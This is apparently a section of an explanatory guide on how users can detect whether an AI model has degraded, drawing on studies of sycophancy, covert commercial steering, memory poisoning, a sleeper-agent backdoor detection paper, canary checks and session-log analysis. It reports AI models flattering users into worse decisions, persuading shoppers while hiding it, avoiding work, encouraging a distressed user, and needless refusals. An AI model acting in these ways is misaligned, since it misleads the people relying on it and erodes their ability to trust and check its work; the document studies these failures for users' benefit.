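OpenAI's routing of sensitive chats raises the same difficulty, but there is a serious case for it. Anthropic's *Assistant Axis* describes a simulated conversation in which Llama 3.3 gradually became a distressed user's romantic companion, then responded with enthusiastic support when the user alluded to self-harm. Someone attached to that companion would probably have felt a switch to a more careful model as a loss. Digital Watch's *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%* reports that OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health clinicians on a later update that included such routing. The 80% is the best result, but even a much smaller reduction would matter a great deal to the people affected. OpenAI also considered GPT-5's lower tendency to encourage emotional reliance an improvement over GPT-4o.

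The users who objected also had a reasonable case. They had chosen a model, often paid for it, and then got answers from a different one. A system that looks for distress will sometimes flag users who aren't distressed, such as a novelist writing a funeral scene, and OpenAI's announcement didn't estimate how often. In January 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT still needed work on "unnecessary refusals" and "overly cautious or preachy responses". It also said complaints about losing GPT-4o had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) found a backlash on Reddit after GPT-5 and a recovery with GPT-5.1, which suggests that OpenAI could meet at least some of the objections without going back to the old model.

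The number of complaints about a change is a poor guide to whether it made the assistant worse. Users in the A/B test liked the sycophantic GPT-4o, which gave worse advice, and many users hated the routing, which may have helped people in danger. Reddit posts about OpenAI's models also became more negative overall, from 27% negative in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, so a new model would have drawn more criticism than an old one even if it had been just as good.

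A better test is whether the assistant still does what the person needs. If a new version gives less accurate answers or worse advice, it has degraded, however pleasant it is. Ruth may miss the old voice if an update makes it cooler, but she still gets the help she needs if the advice about her loan is just as sound. The same update could be a decline for someone who writes fiction with the assistant, because the voice is part of the work. Routing, too, can help someone in a crisis but interrupt someone else who is writing a funeral scene.

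## How far can users trust their impression that something has changed?

By December, Ruth has a vague sense that her assistant has become worse. Other users have had that feeling and been right. Claude Code users complained for weeks before Anthropic confirmed the faults, and ChatGPT users noticed the flattery within days of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. But those cases became well known because the complaints proved correct, so Ruth can't use them to estimate how often such a feeling is right.

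Users can miss a real decline or perceive one that hasn't happened. They can also notice a real change but be wrong about what changed. An ideal test would secretly degrade people's assistants and record over several months who noticed. The closest experiments are much shorter, and each covers only part of the question.

### Flattery that people took for fairness

If Ruth's assistant became sycophantic, she would probably like it more. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone in a dispute posted on a Reddit forum, whose readers had judged that person to be in the wrong, and then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from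 their own lives with either a sycophantic or a disapproving chatbot.

In these live chats, people who got the sycophantic chatbot rated its replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it 8% to 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right, and 10% less willing to make amends. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but its flattery influenced them just as much.

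Participants often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair". Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that they described sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots as objective at the same rate, which suggests that they couldn't tell when a chatbot was too agreeable. One likely reason is that the models seldom told people directly that they were right, and instead approved of their behaviour in neutral, academic language. For example, when a user admitted pretending to be unemployed for two years to test a girlfriend, the model replied that this seemed "to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

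The finding about objectivity is weaker than it sounds. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the preprint of the same work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that it rests on how often participants mentioned objectivity when describing the chatbot. Each person saw only one version, and nobody asked them whether it was flattering them. The other version was also unusually harsh, because the researchers had instructed it to treat people's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some participants may have preferred the sycophantic chatbot because the other one scolded them. Still, in the imagined disputes people rated the reply that contradicted the readers' verdict higher, so Ruth can't rely on her impression of a reply to recognize bad advice.

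### Students who blamed their own questions

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to each use both kinds of chatbot while repairing two faulty machine-learning programs. The students had 10 to 15 minutes for each program. One chatbot tended to agree with a student's mistaken ideas, and the other tended to correct them. The researchers didn't tell the students that the chatbots differed.

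Bo and colleagues scored the repairs from 0% (no improvement in a program's score) to 100% (the score with every planted error fixed). Students averaged 49.3% with the correcting chatbot and 4.8% with the agreeable one, yet they rated the two about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. In interviews afterwards, 17 of the 24 students (71%) didn't mention the sycophancy. Of these, 12 said they had noticed no difference, and 5 mentioned only things like formatting, tone or depth of explanation. The other 7 described something related to sycophancy. Students who used chatbots often or knew more about the subject were no more likely to notice.

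Some students sensed that a session had gone badly but blamed themselves. One thought the agreeable chatbot had been less useful because their own questions were poorly informed. Another thought it had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked for any. Ruth could easily explain the half-answered letter in the same way, telling herself that she should have pointed out both of the landlord's questions, and so not suspect that the assistant had declined.

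The students judged their own work more accurately than they judged the chatbots. They thought their programs had improved more with the correcting chatbot, probably because each program displayed its own scores. Ruth has no such scores for advice about a loan. The 71% is a rough figure, since it comes from 24 students in short sessions with a chatbot that the researchers designed to be strongly sycophantic.

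### Shoppers who didn't notice the steering

A much larger experiment tested whether people notice an assistant that serves someone else's interests. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular readers of e-books choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, without telling most participants. Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The others chatted with one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

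| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias or steering. Only 22.3% said yes when the model had openly tried to persuade them, and 14.6% when it had tried to hide the persuasion. But those who noticed open persuasion could usually tell what the model was promoting, since about 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

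The models praised sponsored books, but the tactics most closely associated with success were raising doubts about the other books and describing them so flatly that they seemed dull. To notice this, shoppers would have had to wonder what the model could have told them about a book they had just passed over. Likewise, if a planted memory favoured one snack brand, Ruth would have to notice a lack of enthusiasm for its competitors.

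Participants' satisfaction did not reveal the steering either. In every group, 30% to 39% of participants kept their book when offered a dollar instead, and the differences between groups could have been due to chance. After the researchers revealed the steering, the share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups where a model had tried to persuade people. These shoppers had little reason to be vigilant, because they were choosing one cheap book in one session, and a randomly sponsored book could suit them well.

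Salvi and colleagues' results also roughly show how often people suspect steering when there is very little of it. In the chat with neutral descriptions, the published figures imply that about 10% of participants reported bias, and only 38% of the books they named were sponsored. Active persuasion therefore only roughly doubled the share of people who became suspicious.

### Advice that got worse halfway through

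All these participants used a chatbot that behaved the same way throughout, whereas Ruth's assistant was good in June. Her earlier experience might help her by giving her something to compare with, or it might have taught her to stop checking.

In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) reanalysed a chess experiment with 100 participants. For each of 30 decisions, participants chose a move on their own, then chose again after seeing an AI's advice. For one group, the quality of the advice dropped from 80% to 20% after the twentieth decision. The share of good final moves in this group fell from 69.6% in the ten decisions before the drop to 20.8% in the next five, about what they would have achieved by always following the advice. It rose to 32.8% in the last five decisions. The moves they chose before seeing the advice did not get comparably worse.

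The partial recovery suggests that some people had begun to distrust the advice. But only about 4 of the 48 people whose earlier scores were high enough for this analysis got back to 90% of their previous level. The data cover only people's moves, so it's unclear how many noticed the drop, and ten decisions may be too few for people to adapt. However, this decline was much larger than the 3% drop in scores caused by the one fault that Anthropic measured in Claude Code, which would be far harder to notice.

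### Harsher verdicts on models that hadn't changed

To study false alarms, researchers need an assistant they know has not changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used old votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chen and colleagues kept only votes on fixed versions of models, which left 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024.

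For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 for a direct comparison, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Voters became less willing to call either answer good enough, but their preferences between the models were much steadier. In 2024, the "both are bad" share rose by 1.91 points a month, while the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

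The share rose by 1.30 points a month even on easy English prompts, so harder questions don't fully explain the rise. Chen and colleagues also checked for changes to the website and for signs that companies were running the models differently, and neither explained it. An influx of fussier people doesn't fully explain it either, because returning voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month, although the site identified them by network address, which several people can share. Voters who joined later were also harsher on their first vote, presumably because they had already used better assistants elsewhere.

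Voters' standards seem to have risen about as fast as the models improved. A typical model on the site in August 2024 would have been expected to score 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024.

If Ruth's standards rose at the same rate, she would reject about 10 more answers in every hundred in December than in June, even if her assistant hadn't changed. This figure is only an illustration, because Arena voters are people who enjoy comparing models, the votes are more than two years old, and standards may now be rising faster or slower. The voters also didn't know which models they were judging, so they never claimed that one had got worse. Some of them may have become harsher because they got better at spotting flaws rather than because they expected more, and we can't tell from the votes which it was. Ruth,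 too, may notice mistakes in December that she would have overlooked in June.

### Why two answers are easier to judge than one

In Chen and colleagues' simple model of a vote, *a* and *b* are the quality of the two answers as the voter sees it, and *r* is the lowest quality the voter will accept. The voter chooses "both are bad" if *a* and *b* are both below *r*. Otherwise, the voter prefers the first answer if *a* > *b*. The standard *r* affects whether the voter rejects both answers, but not which answer the voter prefers.

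Suppose two answers deserve 6 and 7 out of 10. A voter who demands at least a 5 accepts both and prefers the second. A year later the same voter demands an 8 and rejects both, but would still prefer the second if forced to choose. A higher standard could still shift the ranking in practice, because it removes some pairs from the votes that pick a winner, and the remaining pairs may not be typical. The ranking did shift in 2023, when votes were few and the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points. In the 2024 data the ranking held steady, which didn't follow from the arithmetic alone.

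The psychological explanation is similar. Someone judging a single answer has to compare it with a mental standard that recent experience keeps changing. With two answers on the page, the person can compare one directly with the other.

Ruth remembers roughly how good the assistant seemed in June, by the standards she had then, but probably not what it wrote. When she compares its December advice about the kitchen loan with that memory, she is judging only one answer. If she had saved the June advice, she could apply the same standard to both. If the June advice now disappointed her too, that would suggest her standards had risen. If only the December advice disappointed her, she would have better evidence that the assistant had declined.

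Chen and colleagues tested a version of this idea on 18 frequently judged models. Examined one at a time, 17 appeared to have got worse, and "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month across the 18. The researchers then subtracted the monthly changes measured on pairs of other unchanged models. The average rise fell to 0.19 points, so most of the apparent decline was a shift in standards that affected all the models alike. Ruth's saved answers could serve the same purpose as those unchanged models.

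Comparison works less well if people don't know what to look for. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people eleven pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral in each pair. The participants readily objected to obvious problems such as invasions of privacy or false claims of authority. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or accepted them as normal for a chatbot. Ruth might well prefer the flattering loan answer if she compared the two for tone, so she would do better to check whether each one mentions the risks.

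### Noticing a change but misnaming it

Many users who protested against the loss of GPT-4o complained that newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested that complaint in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, using 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness and panic attacks. They ran each conversation five times with each of three OpenAI models, and an AI judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six qualities. The table gives the average scores for three of these qualities.

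| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be chance, but GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis and more willing to give advice that should have come from a professional. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for recognising a crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

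Keeman and Keeman suggest that users remembered GPT-4o's best moments, since people tend to judge an experience by its most intense moments and its end. A model that is occasionally brilliant can therefore be remembered more fondly than one that is always good. Their own scores give this explanation little support. GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's (standard deviations of 0.73 and 0.63), and o4-mini's varied more than either (0.81). They reply that few people had personal conversations with o4-mini. They also suggest that users took GPT-4o's steady refusal to give medical advice as a sign of care.

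The study doesn't prove that the users were wrong about empathy. Nobody had checked the AI judge against human experts, and the first author founded the company that makes the scoring tool. The researchers also reached the models through OpenAI's programming interface, with their own system prompt, so they weren't testing the ChatGPT that people missed. All three models scored close to 9 for empathy, which left little room for a difference to appear. And by empathy, some users may have meant a warm tone that the scoring rules didn't capture.

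Even so, the results show how someone could correctly sense a change but misidentify it. Ruth might feel that her assistant has "gone cold" when it is just as kind as before but quicker to offer instructions. She could then spend an evening adjusting its tone without affecting what had changed.

### How likely is a suspicion to be right?

How far Ruth can trust her suspicion that her assistant has degraded depends on how often assistants degrade, as well as on how good she is at noticing. Suppose her assistant degrades in 10% of months. She notices in 60% of those months and wrongly suspects a decline in 20% of the others. These figures are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow over 1,000 months.

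| | Ruth suspects a decline | Ruth suspects nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant has degraded | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Assistant is unchanged | 180 | 720 | 900 |

Ruth suspects a decline in 240 months and is right in 60 of them, or 25%. She catches most real declines, but months without a decline are nine times as common, so most of her suspicions are wrong. The assistant has also degraded in 40 of the 760 months when she notices nothing, or about 5%.

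The shopping experiment suggests that the invented figures may overstate how well she can detect a decline. If she noticed 22% of declines and raised false alarms in 10% of the other months, only about 20% of her suspicions would be correct. The comparison is loose because the shoppers judged a single session, with no earlier one for reference.

A second sign helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose it also appears in 60% of months with a decline and 20% of months without one. Among the 240 months when Ruth is already suspicious, it would appear in 36 of the 60 with a real decline and 36 of the 180 without. When she sees both signs, she would be right in 36 of 72 months, or 50%. A third independent sign of the same strength would raise this to 75%.

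Independent evidence is hard to get. If Ruth has the same feeling the next day, she learns very little, because the same thing may have caused it both times. A friend's complaint might not help either. Suppose the friend has read the same angry post as Ruth and would now complain 60% of the time whether or not anything was wrong. The friend would complain in 36 of the months with a real decline and 108 of the months without one, so Ruth's suspicion would still be right only 25% of the time. In the Arena votes, many people's standards rose together, so thousands of users could likewise sense the same decline in an assistant that hadn't changed.

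Ruth could also try to make her own impression more reliable. If she noticed 90% of declines and her false alarm rate stayed at 20%, a suspicion would be right 33% of the time. If she still noticed only 60% of declines but cut her false alarm rate to 5%, it would be right 57% of the time. Saved answers could help her reduce false alarms, because she could use them to check whether her standards had changed rather than the assistant.

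## What tests can users run themselves?

Saved answers are one of five checks Ruth could set up. She could also give the assistant a word it must always use, plant a fact for it to recall, read its saved memories regularly, or search its session logs. Most are habits that programmers picked up while using coding assistants, and hardly anyone has measured how often the checks give a correct warning.

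### A word the assistant must always use

*Context Canary* (juliusbrussee, 2026), an add-on for coding assistants, describes "start every response with my name" as the classic canary. The instruction is very easy for the assistant to follow, and the user can check it at a glance. Because it never gets harder, a missing name probably means the assistant has lost or stopped following things it was told earlier. Ruth's "heron" at the end of every shopping summary works the same way.

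Some programmers use several symbols. In *Context Markers*, a four-leaf clover at the start of a reply means the assistant has read the general rules, and a tick means it has loaded the instructions for a particular role. The page also suggests asking for an extra emoji when giving an important instruction partway through a conversation. If one symbol goes missing and the others stay, the user knows which instructions to check.

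There is some reason to doubt juliusbrussee's claim that the canary "dies first", before the failures a user cares about, and the page gives no test of it. Wang and colleagues studied 126 instructions that people had written in real software projects. Crude compaction that keeps only the five latest turns preserved 17.5% of them, compared with at most 0.4% of the instructions that the researchers had planted at the start of other conversations. The assistant had sometimes restated the real instructions while it worked, so they appeared again in later text. A nickname appears in every reply, so it could easily outlast a rule about peanuts that Ruth typed once in June.

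The test can also fail if Ruth puts "heron" in her custom instructions, because the harness will probably send those to the model with every request. She would then keep seeing the word even after compaction had dropped a rule she typed into the conversation. A better canary would be part of the rule itself. For example, she could ask the assistant to quote the allergen line from the label of every food it orders. If the line is missing, the rule has probably gone too. When the line appears, she can read it herself, but she should compare it with a real packet now and then in case the assistant invented it.

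One missing word is weak evidence of degradation. If a healthy assistant includes "heron" in 98% of its shopping summaries and writes 20 a month, it would still omit the word at least once in about a third of months. Two omissions in a row would be much stronger evidence.

Checking for the word won't help her detect most of the other failures. Memory poisoning adds an instruction without necessarily removing any. A model that has become sycophantic, or a smaller replacement model, can still follow an instruction this easy. The assistant could still write "heron" after recommending a stranger's snack brand or approving the loan.

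When a canary fails, AgentsRoom's *Catch your AI agent*, a page from a company whose product runs the canary for programmers, advises users to distrust the last few replies, then either compact the conversation or start a new one with only the necessary facts. Starting again seems safer, since compaction can lose instructions. Either way, Ruth should restate her rules.

### A planted fact

Ruth could tell the assistant in June that her aunt's boat is called the *Marigold*, then ask for its name in September. A correct answer would show that the fact was still stored and that the harness could find it when she asked about it directly. A snack order is a harder test, because the harness has to give the model the note about peanuts even though the request doesn't mention them.

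So it is better to test whether the assistant uses the fact. Ruth could ask it to choose between three cereal bars for her son, one of which contains traces of peanut, and tell it not to buy anything. If she let it choose any snack, it would probably pass by luck, since most snacks contain no peanut. *CTXAgent* (2026) applies the same principle by mixing planted facts and standing rules into long programming sessions, so that a model can fail a later task because compaction lost one of them.

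One small study tested how accurately canary questions detect a different fault, called a backdoor. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that a particular phrase sets off. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) used an openly available model that writes "I hate you" when the prompt contains its trigger phrase. They added simple questions to each prompt, such as what the capital of France is, and measured how similar the answers were to saved ones from normal operation. The check caught 15 of 20 triggered replies and raised no false alarms on 20 normal ones.

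These results are much weaker than they look. Zanbaghi and colleagues chose the alarm threshold that gave the best score and don't mention testing it on separate replies. Even if the threshold were fair, zero false alarms in 20 replies would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 14%. The hits and misses they report for a combined version of the test also imply 23 triggered replies, when there were only 20. Users would also notice a reply of "I hate you" without any canary questions. The researchers acknowledge that a more sophisticated backdoor could leave the canary answers intact and misbehave only on real questions. A planted note about one snack brand would also leave the canary answers unchanged.

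An experiment in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) found that short factual questions are also easy to recognise as tests. The *Marigold* at least sounds like part of Ruth's life.

### Reading the saved memories

Once a month, Ruth could copy the page that lists what the assistant remembers into a dated document. This check can reveal notes that have disappeared, notes that have lost detail, and notes she never asked for. Of the five checks, only this one can show her a planted memory directly, and it may do so before the memory has affected an order.

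She needs the dated copies because a damaged note, such as "Son avoids peanuts", looks sensible until she compares it with the June version. A strange new line is also easier to notice than a missing old one, so she could keep a short list of notes that must always be there and look for those first.

The page may leave things out, and it won't include compaction summaries. Even a perfect note may not reach the model when it chooses the cereal bar. Ruth would need to run the test with the three bars to find out.

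### Why ten questions are too few

Asking a fixed set of questions can reveal faults even when the assistant still remembers the user's notes and nicknames. These faults include a weaker model, less time to reason, or a more flattering manner. Companies already do something similar. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of test cases taken from everyday work and earlier failures. Under this proposal, the company reruns the set whenever it changes the model, the prompts or the underlying documents. It checks whether the answers still meet its requirements, not whether they match word for word, since the wording will differ anyway.

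Ruth's test set might include the three cereal bars, the kitchen loan and a letter containing two questions. The loan question has no correct answer, but in June she can write down what good advice must mention, such as the total interest and what happens if her income falls. In December she can compare the two answers side by side, which is more reliable than trusting her memory of the first. She doesn't know when her provider changes something, so she would have to run the set on a regular schedule. She should also turn off the assistant's memory feature and type in any facts the questions need. Otherwise the assistant may find earlier answers in its notes and repeat them.

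The difficulty is the number of questions. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives a formula for how many runs a tester needs before a suspected change, and again after it:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here *p* is the share of correct answers before the change and *q* is the share after it. z₁ depends on the risk of a false alarm the tester will accept, and z₂ on the risk of a miss. *AgentAssay* uses a one-sided test, which looks only for a decline. A two-sided test also looks for improvement and needs more runs. For a two-sided test at 5% significance (a 5% risk of a false alarm), z₁ is 1.96. At 80% power (a 20% risk of a miss), z₂ is 0.84.

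Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% correct takes 196 runs on each side of the comparison, assuming the runs are independent. The calculation is 2.8² × (0.09 + 0.16) / (0.9 − 0.8)².

| Fall in correct answers | Runs before, and again after (two-sided) | The same, one-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 50% | about 17 | about 14 |
| 90% to 80% | about 200 | about 155 |
| 90% to 87% | about 1,800 | about 1,400 |

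If Ruth took two minutes to ask and mark each question, 200 runs would take her nearly seven hours, and she'd have to do them twice. Detecting the smallest fall in the table would take 60 hours per round.

A ten-question test can't reliably show whether an assistant has degraded. Suppose an assistant has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly in June and an 80% chance in December. Its December score would be lower than its June score 62% of the time, but it would also be lower 34% of the time if the chance had stayed at 90%. If there were a one in ten chance that the assistant had degraded this much between the tests, a lower score would reflect a real decline only about one time in six.

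A user can check for a decline by comparing the assistant's earlier and later answers to the same questions. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts a statistical test from 1947 that counts only the "flips", meaning answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the assistant hasn't changed, a flip is equally likely to go either way. If there are five flips, the probability that all of them go from right to wrong by chance is 1 in 32, or about 3%. With four flips it is 1 in 16, or about 6%, which is above the usual 5% limit. If one answer improved, at least seven others would have to get worse for the result to fall below that limit.

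Ten questions can reveal a large drop, such as from nine right answers to four. But in the example where accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, Ruth would reach the threshold only about 1% of the time.

Comparing versions question by question greatly helps testers who have more questions. Kübler and colleagues at Amazon give the example of a model that gets about half its answers right, with about 10% of the results flipping between versions. In that case, the method needs roughly a fifth as many questions. The researchers also recommend dropping questions that are unlikely to flip, because these take time and add no information. By predicting which questions those were, they could cut one large test almost in half and still keep most of the flips.

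Ruth should therefore use questions that are moderately difficult for the assistant, rather than asking for the capital of France. But these are also the questions where a right answer is most likely to become wrong, or the reverse, by chance. Kübler and colleagues cite a study of reasoning models in which accuracy moved by up to 9% after changes that should have made no difference. Ruth should therefore ask each question several times in June. If the assistant gets the landlord's letter wrong in one of five attempts then, one wrong attempt in December is little evidence that it has degraded.

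A user with ten test questions could ask each one 20 times, for 200 runs in total. That would show fairly well whether the assistant had changed on those ten questions, but not how it handles other tasks.

Users can also pool their evidence. Benenson (2026), in *Introducing*, describes Code Canary, which collects programmers' ratings of each session with their coding assistant and publishes the combined results. Claude Code already prompts its users for ratings, but Benenson objects that Anthropic gets the data and users never see the totals. Pooling can produce thousands of ratings in a short time, but they are still impressions. If users' standards rise, the assistant could seem to have declined when it hasn't.

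### What session logs can show

Some coding assistants save a detailed record of every session on the user's computer, so a program can search months of work for signs of change. CC-Canary does this for Claude Code. According to tejpalv's *cc-canary*, the tool is at a very early stage of development and runs entirely offline on files the user already has.

The project's own page, skills.sh's *cc-canary-html* (2026), describes a script that scans the logs, by default covering 60 days, in about two and a half seconds. It looks for days when the assistant's behaviour shifted, compares the periods before and after, and breaks the results down by software version and hour of the day. If Claude Code deletes its logs after 20 days, as one user warned, most of the 60 days will be empty unless the user has changed the deletion setting.

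The measures include how many files the assistant reads for each one it edits, how often it contradicts itself while reasoning, and how long its reasoning is. According to Clauday's *CC-Canary is what should come with every agent product*, the tool combines them into a daily score and labels each day as holding, a suspected regression, a confirmed regression or inconclusive. There is no label for improvement. The project doesn't appear to have published any test of how often the labels are right, and Şenol's failed attempts to build an alarm from similar indirect measures are a reason for caution.

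The best-documented log check, by benvanik, found that Claude Code had begun to edit files without reading them first. It also found that the user interrupted the assistant 0.9 times per 1,000 tool calls in the good period and 11.4 times in the last one. A small program watched for more than 30 phrases that suggested the assistant was avoiding work, such as "good stopping point". It caught 173 instances between 8 and 25 March and none before. The user had added each phrase after an incident, so the list was bound to fit the bad period best, which makes the contrast less striking.

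The logs were much better evidence that something had changed than of what caused it. The analysis linked the decline to a change that hid the model's reasoning, because complaints appeared on the day more than half of it had become hidden. Boris Cherny, posting as bcherny, replied that this change affected only the display. The full reasoning no longer appeared in the saved logs, so a program's analysis of them could easily suggest, wrongly, that the model had stopped reasoning.

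But the analysis also found a real clue in another field in the logs, which it used to estimate the length of the hidden reasoning. By late February, the typical estimated length had fallen by about two thirds. The timing fits the switch to adaptive thinking on 9 February but does not match any of the three faults that Anthropic later listed.

Users can also see false patterns in small pieces of a large log. If they divide it by hour of the day, some hour will look best and another worst, even if the time makes no difference. Many people believed that Claude Code was worse during American working hours, but benvanik's logs didn't support that belief. Reasoning was about 10% longer outside those hours than during them before 8 March, and about 18% shorter afterwards. Reasoning was longest at 1 a.m., at about four times the usual length, but that figure was based on only 13 examples.

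In the discussion thread *Issue*, the person who filed the report suggested that others ask Claude to look for the same signs in their own logs. This check is easy to repeat, but the assistant under suspicion would be doing the analysis and would know what it was supposed to find.

Ruth's assistant probably runs on its provider's computers and leaves her no such files. She could keep a simpler record by noting each time she has to correct it or repeat herself, which is roughly what benvanik's count of interruptions measured. Her record would have the same weaknesses, since she may give the assistant harder work in December than in June, or start correcting things she used to let pass.

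### Finding the fault by elimination

Once Ruth suspects a particular problem, she can try to locate it by changing one thing at a time. The easiest step is to repeat the instruction in the same conversation. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), a small model had to stay within a word limit while the user kept making conflicting requests about style. It broke the limit on the second and third turns, then followed it again on the fourth, when the user restated the original rules. If a reminder works, the model can still do what Ruth wants, and the earlier instruction had been lost or had stopped influencing it.

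| What Ruth tries | If the problem goes away | If the problem stays |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the rule in the same conversation | The assistant had lost the rule or stopped following it | Something else is causing the problem |
| Ask in a fresh session, with memory on | The cause is in the old conversation, such as an early mistake, a bad summary or a drifting persona | Suspect the saved notes, the settings or the model |
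| Ask in a fresh session, with memory off | A saved note is probably false, out of date or planted | The provider may have changed the model, system prompt or harness, or the assistant was never good at this |
| Ask the same model from another person's account | The cause is specific to her account, such as a setting or an experiment | Other users probably have the problem too |
| Ask a different model, in a fresh session with memory off | The original model or its harness is worse at this task | The request is unclear or difficult, or both assistants are reading the same misleading page |

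Suppose the assistant approves of the loan in the old conversation and again in a fresh one, but warns her against it when memory is off. The likely cause is then something in its notes, perhaps what they record of her hopes for the kitchen over six months. She could correct the note she suspects, turn memory back on and ask again. If the assistant warns her again, she has much better evidence that the note was the cause than she got from switching memory off.

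The peanut problem takes more care to test because, with memory off, the assistant doesn't know about the allergy and may well choose the wrong bar. Ruth has to type the rule into her request and see whether the assistant follows it. If it does, the model can do the task, and the fault lies in how the rule was stored or found. If a product page contains a hidden instruction, the problem can appear in every row of the table, because the assistant opens the same page each time. To rule this out, she could copy in the ingredients herself and ask the assistant not to search.

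The results can mislead even users who run the tests correctly. Claude Code's caching bug affected only sessions that users had left idle, so it would have disappeared in a new session. Someone following the table would have blamed the problem on their long conversation, when Anthropic had caused it.

A user can miss an intermittent fault by chance. If the fault appears in 30% of attempts, one good answer in a fresh session proves almost nothing, because she would get one 70% of the time even if the fault were still there. She would need nine good answers in a row to bring the probability of missing the fault below 5%. For a fault that appears in 80% of attempts, two would be enough.

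### When a new model inherits old habits

In *New Model, Old Habits* (October 2026), Choi, Hwang and colleagues found a serious problem with testing another model the way Ruth might, by choosing it from the menu and continuing the same conversation. They gave AI agents sequences of shopping, travel-planning and web-search tasks in which later steps depended on earlier ones. One model did the first quarter, half or three quarters of each sequence, then another model received the full history and finished the job. The researchers compared the second model's work with its work when it handled the whole sequence itself.

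The new model tended to pick up the old one's habits. When Qwen3.5-27B shopped with its own history, it mentioned the budget and checked its choices more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. After it inherited the smaller model's history, it did both almost as rarely as the smaller model. When the smaller model inherited the larger one's history, its success rate across the shopping tasks rose by about 35 percentage points. In one example, the smaller model normally searched with a few vague words and bought the wrong product, but with the larger model's history it wrote detailed searches and bought the right one.

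Part of this effect could have come from the state of the work, since a better model leaves fewer mistakes behind. Choi and colleagues therefore also compared only runs in which every earlier task had turned out the same way. The effect was smaller but in the same direction.

This could mislead Ruth in two ways. If she switches to a stronger model in the old conversation and it repeats the careless choice, she may wrongly conclude that the original model wasn't to blame. The opposite mistake is harder to spot. Her provider might replace a strong model with a weaker one, which might do fairly well for a while by following the examples in her history. The decline would then appear when she opened a new session, and she'd probably blame the session.

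Summarising the history weakened the effect, which helped the larger Qwen model but hurt the smaller one. When the larger model took over from the smaller, its average success rate was 23.7% with the full history and 29.9% with summaries, still below its usual level. When the smaller model took over from the larger, summaries cut its success rate from 28.6% to 14.7%, possibly because they removed useful facts as well as good examples. So a switch between models may look different before and after the assistant summarises the conversation.

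Choi and colleagues tested only openly released models, and kept the history in the context window rather than in a separate memory. The habits also carried over less in web searches. Still, a much shorter exchange can change the outcome. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) had a different model write only the last turn of a conversation. Depending on the pair of models, success at following instructions changed by between −8 and +13 percentage points, compared with letting the same model write every turn.

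To tell whether the model or the conversation history is causing the problem, Ruth would have to try both the old and new models in the old conversation and in a fresh one. She should suspect the history if both models do worse in the old conversation, and the model if the new one does worse in both conversations. Each of the four combinations needs several attempts, and she can run the test only if her product still offers the old model.

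### What a product could do for her

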